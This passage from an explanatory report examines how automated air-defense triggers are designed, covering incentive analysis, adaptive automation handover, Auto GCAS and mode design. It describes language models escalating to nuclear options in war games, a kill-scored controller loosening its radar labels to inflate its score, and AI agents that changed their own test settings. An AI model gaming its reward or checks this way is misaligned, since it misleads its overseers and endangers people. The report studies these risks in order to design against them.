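The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts. A government that relied on such a model would have trouble predicting its advice even in a situation it had already tested. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

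Jensen and colleagues summarize two earlier studies, both from 2024, with broadly similar results. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern in games among invented nations. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Comparing models with people helps show whether a high rate of escalation comes from the models or from the scenario.

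None of these studies tested an air defense, and developers have since released newer models than those in the 2026 studies. The games are evidence about what might happen if governments let language models choose their responses in a crisis, but a Phalanx cannot threaten a nuclear strike. The most relevant finding for fixed triggers is the narrower one that an opponent that can't tell an accident from an attack has to respond to what it sees.

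### Influence without an incentive

A system influences its trigger if its actions make the trigger more likely to fire. It has an incentive to do so only if firing the trigger improves a score its designers trained it to raise. The Jarrett's gun had no such score. It fired at the chaff because of its rule or a fault, and the result did not make it more likely to fire at chaff again.

Repeated training can blur this difference. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change what they predict once people act on them. They write the data distribution as D(θ) because it depends on the model's settings, θ, and ask what happens if engineers keep retraining the model on data its previous version helped create.

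Suppose software predicts how many hostile flights will approach a base each day, and the commander sends out one patrol for each predicted flight. Without patrols there would be 10 flights a day, but each patrol provokes half a flight more on average. The software predicts 10, and 15 arrive. After retraining it predicts 15, and 17.5 arrive. With further retraining, both numbers approach 20. The predictions are then accurate, but half of the flights happen only because the predictions led the commander to send patrols.

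Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the training error curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of that error can change. For ordinary squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit in the example is one extra flight per patrol. If each patrol provoked more than one, the predictions and the flights would both keep growing.

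Training does not reward the software for provoking flights here, because each round only fits it to recent data. That would change if engineers tried many versions in the field and kept whichever made the smallest prediction errors. They might then select a version that makes flights easier to predict by provoking the same number every day.

A counter-drone gun could enter a similar loop. Suppose its operators record everything it destroys as hostile and use those records to train the next version. A bird that the gun shot by mistake then becomes an example of a drone, and the next version is more likely to shoot birds.

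### How to find an incentive in a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to identify a system's incentives before anyone builds it. A causal influence diagram has a node for each decision the system makes, each relevant fact about the world, and each part of the score. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Engineers can use the diagram to work out which facts the system may have an incentive to observe and which to control.

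For a controller that chooses its radar's settings and receives a point for each kill, the main path is:

radar setting → label on the track → launch → kills → score

The controller launches at any track labeled "hostile", so the label is the trigger variable. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the system's decision to its score, as the label does.

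Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive. It exists if, for every best way of deciding, changing only the label to the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected score.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) distinguishes controlling a variable from responding to one. A good controller should adjust its radar in response to rain, but should not adjust it so that birds register as missiles. The paper also corrects an earlier definition by Everitt and colleagues, which judged a system's incentives by what it would gain if it could set a variable to any value. By that standard, a controller might have an incentive to fill the sky with slow missiles, although it has no way to do so.

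The arrows in a causal diagram have to show real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that predict the same data however the system behaves, but only one diagram in each pair identifies the incentives correctly. Engineers therefore cannot rely on operating records alone to choose the right diagram. In a simulator, they can change the labels directly and check whether the number of kills changes.

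### A controller scored on kills

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the controller can choose a strict or a loose radar setting. On an ordinary day, the radar follows 10 missiles and 1,000 harmless objects, such as birds and debris. The controller launches at every object labeled "hostile" and destroys 90 percent of them.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles labeled hostile | 9 | 10 |
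| Harmless objects labeled hostile | 1 | 20 |
| Missiles destroyed | 8.1 | 9 |
| Harmless objects destroyed | 0.9 | 18 |
| Score, if every kill counts | 9 | 27 |

Training on this score favors the loose setting, which triples the score while stopping less than one extra missile. The test keeps the loose setting but gives each track the label it would have had under the strict one. The score then drops from 27 to 9, so the controller has an incentive to control the labels. This can happen even if the controller doesn't understand birds or missiles, because training reinforces whatever raised the score.

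Engineers can prevent the controller from using the radar setting to bring about its own trigger conditions by letting only the crew choose that setting. The controller then decides only which interceptor to launch and when. However, the system adapts more slowly. If heavy rain reduced the strict setting's detections from nine missiles to six, the controller could not change the setting to compensate, and three more missiles would go unrecognized until the crew changed it.

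The cut also has to block every path by which the controller can influence its score. If the controller can time its shots so that debris from one interception looks like several new missiles, it can still raise its score without tampering with the radar.

Alternatively, engineers can leave the labels out of the score by rewarding the controller for measuring the positions of all tracks accurately, whatever their labels. The labels would still decide what the system shoots at, but they would not affect the score. The controller would then learn nothing about how to stop missiles. It might also still pick the loose setting if that happened to improve its measurements, and so influence the labels without having an incentive to do so.

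An automated defense system rewarded for the share of its shots that hit could still bring about the conditions that fire its own trigger. A slow bird could be easier to hit than a missile, so adding birds to the list of targets would raise the hit rate.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls some parts of a situation "delicate" and proposes giving no credit for gains that come through them. The labels would be a good example. Engineers would count a kill only if the strict setting would also have labeled the track hostile. The controller would then score 9 with either setting, so it would have no incentive to choose the loose one or to avoid it. This approach also requires a reliable model of how the radar would have labeled each track under the setting the controller did not choose.

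A more familiar solution is to score the controller on what the objects really were, with one point for each missile it destroys and minus one for each harmless object. The strict setting then scores 7.2 and the loose one −9. The labels remain on the path, so the controller still has an incentive to control them, but that incentive now generally favors correct labels. This works only if somebody knows what each object was, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible after a battle at sea. If the penalty for destroying a harmless object were less than a nineteenth of the reward for destroying a missile, the loose setting would again score higher.

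### Why there are no known cases in weapons

The lack of known cases means different things for different weapons. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then code. This code does not optimize a score, so errors can result from the systems' design, use or surroundings, but not from attempts to fire more often.

Many trained systems also have no incentive to bring about the conditions that fire their triggers. An image classifier that learns from a fixed set of labeled pictures cannot change those pictures, so nothing it does during training makes a drone more likely to appear. The incentive can arise when engineers train software by trial and error, let its actions affect its own sensors or targets, and reward it for engagements. In software experiments, AI agents have sometimes changed the settings of their own tests, but those agents were not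 weapons.

The lack of public reports of this happening with newer weapons is weak evidence that it hasn't. Armed forces rarely disclose what score they used in training, and a controller that had learned to loosen its own criteria could look the same from the outside as one whose designers had made them too broad. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the training score and a record of every radar setting the software changed before the shot.

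## How can the handover, and the return to human control, be designed?

Engineers have studied adaptive automation since the 1970s, examining when a task should pass from a person to a machine and back while both are at work. In most designs, the machine takes over part of the work when the operator has too much to do. It returns the work when the workload falls, because people also perform badly when they have too little to do. A preset trigger in an air defense system is a simple form of adaptive automation, but the task handed to the machine may be the decision to fire.

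### Four kinds of trigger

*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes four kinds of trigger for aircraft cockpits. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski) discusses much the same kinds for warships and recommends combining them.

| Trigger | What causes the handover | Main weakness |
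|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Something happens outside, such as a missile coming within a set range | Ignores how well the operator is coping |
| Operator performance | Reactions slow down or work piles up | Operators do too few measurable things per minute, and their reaction times vary widely |
| Physiological signs | Heart rate, pupil size or brain activity changes | The signs lag behind the workload |
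| Workload model | A formula estimates the load, for example from the number of tracks | Only as good as the theory behind it |

Triggers based on critical events are the easiest to build and check, because commanders can agree on the events before a mission. Triggers based on how the crew is coping are harder, because coping is difficult to measure. Laboratory researchers often give people a second task and measure how much worse they do at it, which is impractical in a real control room. The system could instead wait for the operator to ask for help, but an overloaded operator would probably neglect to ask.

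Physiological signs can also mislead, since people under strain may try harder and keep performing well. A Dutch report, *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, warns that operators constantly adapt to their task, so if the task also adapts to them, the combination can easily become unstable. Suppose a system takes ten tracks away from a stressed sailor. The sailor's heart rate falls, so the system gives the tracks back. The heart rate then rises, and the system takes them away again.

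### Critical events in air defense

In a 1985 report on electronic warfare for a US Navy weapons center, Barnes and Grossman divided critical-event triggers into three kinds, which Parasuraman and colleagues summarize:

- **Emergency logic:** the machine carries out the whole response without the pilot, for example when it detects a surface-to-air missile within a critical range.
- **Executive logic:** the machine prepares the response, and the pilot makes the final decision.
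- **Automated display logic:** the machine takes over the less important display work so that the pilot can concentrate on the rest.

Parasuraman and colleagues cited Aegis as a system that already worked this way. In their account, when an enemy aircraft came within a set range, a mode called "automatic special" prepared a missile, but the operator still pressed the fire button. The Auto-Special mode that Scharre later saw at Dahlgren fires without anyone pressing a button. Either the Navy changed what the name means or the label in one of the accounts is wrong. An order to use a mode should therefore state what the ship will do in it.

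They added that the Aegis rules were deliberately few and simple, so that the person planning a mission could understand their consequences. But they thought the rules might still interact in unforeseen ways, and Aegis operators later expressed the same worry to Montgomery.

de Greef and Arciszewski use critical events as a safety net for single tracks. The computer steps in if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain distance or has not identified a track by a certain range. This trigger depends on what the crew has failed to do as well as on what the missile is doing, so nothing changes hands while the crew is keeping up. In the earlier time budget, that would give a crew up to 40 seconds against the subsonic missile and eight against the supersonic one. The disadvantage is that the computer acts at the last moment, when a supervisor has the least time to veto a mistake.

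### The Dutch naval experiments

In the Dutch system, the crew and the computer each keep their own picture of every track, even when the crew is in charge. The computer's role can be set at four levels. At the lowest level, the crew can look up the computer's assessment. At the second, the computer warns the crew when the two pictures differ. At the third, it acts but alerts the crew, who can intervene. At the highest, it acts alone. To relieve a busy crew, the system moves some tracks to a higher level.

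De Greef and Arciszewski first tested whether the traffic around a ship predicts how hard people feel they are working. Eighteen university students had to identify every ship and aircraft within 38 nautical miles on a simplified display. The easiest scenario had 9 tracks, one of which behaved in a hostile way, the middle one had 19, with 7 hostile, and the hardest had 34, with 16 hostile. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the average ratings clearly differed among all three scenarios. This supports using the number and type of tracks as a trigger, at least for beginners.

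The second experiment used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy at a realistic workstation. Two of the scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, and two involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack. Each lasted about 20 minutes. The participants performed clearly better with adaptive automation than without it, but reported about the same workload and trust. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an efficiency gain of 60 percent overall, and 65 percent in the more complicated scenarios, in an evaluation with eight naval officers.

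That evaluation found no negative side effects. But eight people working for short periods are very unlikely to encounter an error that occurs once in thousands of tracks, so the result is weak evidence about how often such a system would engage the wrong target.

In the runs without adaptive automation, participants rated their workload no higher in the smuggling scenarios than in the conventional ones, even though a larger share of tracks was ambiguous, more tracks were waiting for identification, and the participants responded more slowly. De Greef and Arciszewski think they kept their workload comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of ignoring the rest. One participant admitted that his rating should have been at the maximum for much of the time, because he had not finished the work. A trigger based only on how busy the crew felt would not have fired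 while the crew was falling behind.

### A takeover that already saves pilots

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of this kind cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focused too long on a target.

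The system predicts the aircraft's path from its navigation data and performance, and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

A rough calculation shows how late that is. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 meters per second, so it loses 100 meters of height every second. A 5 g pull-up bends its path into a curve with a radius of about 1,000 meters, and the jet loses 140 meters before it levels out. If the roll and the start of the pull take 1.5 seconds, it loses another 150 meters in that time. The system therefore has to act at about 290 meters, or 2.9 seconds before impact.

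Waiting this long keeps the system from disturbing a pilot who is flying low on purpose, because that pilot will normally have pulled up already. With an extra safety margin of 300 meters, it would act almost six seconds before impact and interrupt many deliberate maneuvers. Colonel Matthew Crowell of the Air Force Safety Center, who has used it since 2014, says in The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) that it "works completely in the background".

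The takeover ends when the danger has passed. In *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, Host describes a version of the system that first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it takes temporary control, steers the jet out of danger and then hands back control. It needs no timer because the prediction that started the takeover also shows when it can stop. Lockheed Martin describes a case in which an F-16 student pilot passed out. The system leveled the wings and began to climb, and the pilot woke up and pulled harder.

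Air Combat Command reports that by the fall of 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate under test conditions was below about one in 560.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest public count. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures when she announced that Israel would install the system. The count is probably out of date, since Lockheed Martin's own page gives the same numbers and refers to 2020 as the future. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates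 that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground.

Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgment. The Mobility Forum reports that the system activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center thought all three should count. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers (*U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

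### Why avoiding the ground is easier than air defense

Auto GCAS only has to predict its own jet's path over terrain that is already mapped. An air defense system has to identify another aircraft and infer its pilot's intent, and an adversary may jam its radar or imitate a friendly aircraft. Auto GCAS can also wait until the last instant without making its maneuver less likely to work, while an air defense system that waits may lose its chance to intercept.

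Mistaken pull-ups also do less harm than mistaken air-defense shots. An unnecessary pull-up usually disturbs the pilot for a few seconds, though it could expose a low-flying jet to enemy fire. If an unnecessary pull-up is a thousandth as bad as a crash, the firing rule would justify pulling up at a collision risk of only 0.1 percent. An air defense system that fires at a harmless aircraft may kill everyone on board, so it needs much stronger evidence and more protection against error.

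### Designing the way in

Requiring a second, independent sensor to agree can prevent an engagement based on a false radar track. In a hypothetical example, a radar mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, and an infrared camera wrongly confirms one in 50 of those mistakes, so together they would be wrong about one aircraft in 50,000. But if the radar detects 95 of 100 missiles and the camera confirms 90 percent of those 95, the automatic mode would engage only about 86. The system can send unconfirmed detections to an operator, but this takes time, and fog could prevent the camera from confirming anything. Firing software that learns from experience should not control either sensor's settings.

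Limiting where the automatic mode may fire can protect aircraft that the software has misidentified. If the automatic mode may not fire into the corridor that returning aircraft use, it can't shoot down a jet there, even if the jet's IFF set is broken and the software has labeled it a missile. The crew then has to defend the corridor in semi-automatic mode, and a real missile may get through while someone decides whether to fire.

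Limiting the mode to certain types of target protects other aircraft only if the software classifies them correctly. Such a limit did not protect the F/A-18 in 2003, because the Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. A limit on area is often more dependable, because it relies on the track's position rather than the system's classification of the object. Neither limit is reliable against a false track, because its position is wrong as well.

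### Designing the way out

If automatic mode starts and ends at the same threshold, the system can switch back and forth when the measured quantity hovers around that threshold. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving prevent this. In the invented example below, two systems enter automatic mode when there are five hostile tracks. One leaves as soon as there are fewer than five, while the other leaves only when one or none remains.

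| Minute | Hostile tracks | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic |
| 2 | 5 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 3 | 4 | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
| 4 | 5 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 5 | 4 | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
| 6 | 5 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 7 | 3 | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
| 8 | 1 | Semi-automatic | Semi-automatic |

The single threshold causes six mode changes in eight minutes, and the pair causes two. But with the pair, the ship spends six minutes in automatic mode instead of three, which exposes friendly aircraft for longer. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that rapid switching could harm performance, because operators need time to pick up a task again. They thought a very long automatic period could also harm it.

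Automatic expiry limits how long an automatic mode stays on if the crew forgets to switch it off. If six friendly aircraft pass a ship every hour, 60 will pass while the mode is on if it is left on for ten hours. If the mode expires after 15 minutes and the crew activates it for four separate raids, only six will pass while it is on. But the time could run out during a raid, so the system should warn the crew beforehand and drop to semi-automatic mode rather than stand-by, which is the mode the Stark's gun was in when the missiles hit. If the period is too short, the crew may start renewing it by reflex, and the mode could again stay on when it isn't needed.

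People also need an accurate picture of what is happening when they take back control. The Dutch system could help because it can list the tracks on which the crew and the computer disagree. The computer could also finish the engagements it had begun while the crew handled new tracks. During this short overlap, each track would need to be clearly marked as the crew's or the computer's, or a sailor might assume that the computer was handling a missile when it was not.

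### Showing the mode and adjusting it

Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that pilots always know what the automation is doing and be able to anticipate when tasks will change hands. A weapon's display should therefore show the name of the mode and what the operator's next action will cause. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders were relying on launchers in standby as a safeguard. A plain warning could have read: "One track meets the firing criteria. Setting launchers to ready will fire."

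The system could also prompt for confirmation in that situation, which would delay the response to a real attack by a second or two. Staff at a battalion command post can see their batteries' modes only while the data link works. If the link fails, the display should show the mode as unknown, because the last reported setting may be wrong.

After the 2003 losses, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over the steps of an engagement. Designers can provide this by letting the crew set the level of automation separately for classifying a track, identifying it, assessing the threat and engaging it. An operator who distrusts the computer's identifications could take over that step and leave the rest automatic. But four tasks with four levels each allow 256 combinations, far more than a crew can practice. Offering only a few tested combinations would give operators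 most of the benefit and be much easier to learn and display.

### Testing against friendly traffic

Before enabling an automatic mode, a commander could have staff run recordings of recent friendly flights through the software, with weapons disabled, and list every track that met the firing criteria. A test that uses only missiles cannot show how often the system would fire on a friendly aircraft. Staff could then repeat the test with the IFF replies removed. In 2003 this might have revealed that a normal descent toward Ali Al Salem air base could look like an anti-radiation missile.

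If one friendly flight in 1,000 meets the criteria, staff would need to check recordings of about 3,000 independent flights to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does. These tests cost little compared with an aircraft, but the air force and the army have to share their recordings. Staff also need to test the criteria on missile tracks, or they may protect every friendly jet with a rule too narrow to stop an attack.

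Finding a fault helps only if somebody acts on it. Hawley writes that tests had already shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not include a warning about it. A commander could prevent a repeat by keeping the automatic mode off until engineers have corrected each fault or the crew has practiced recognizing it. That could delay the use of an urgently needed defense, so the commander would also need the authority to accept a known fault, and would have to record the reason.
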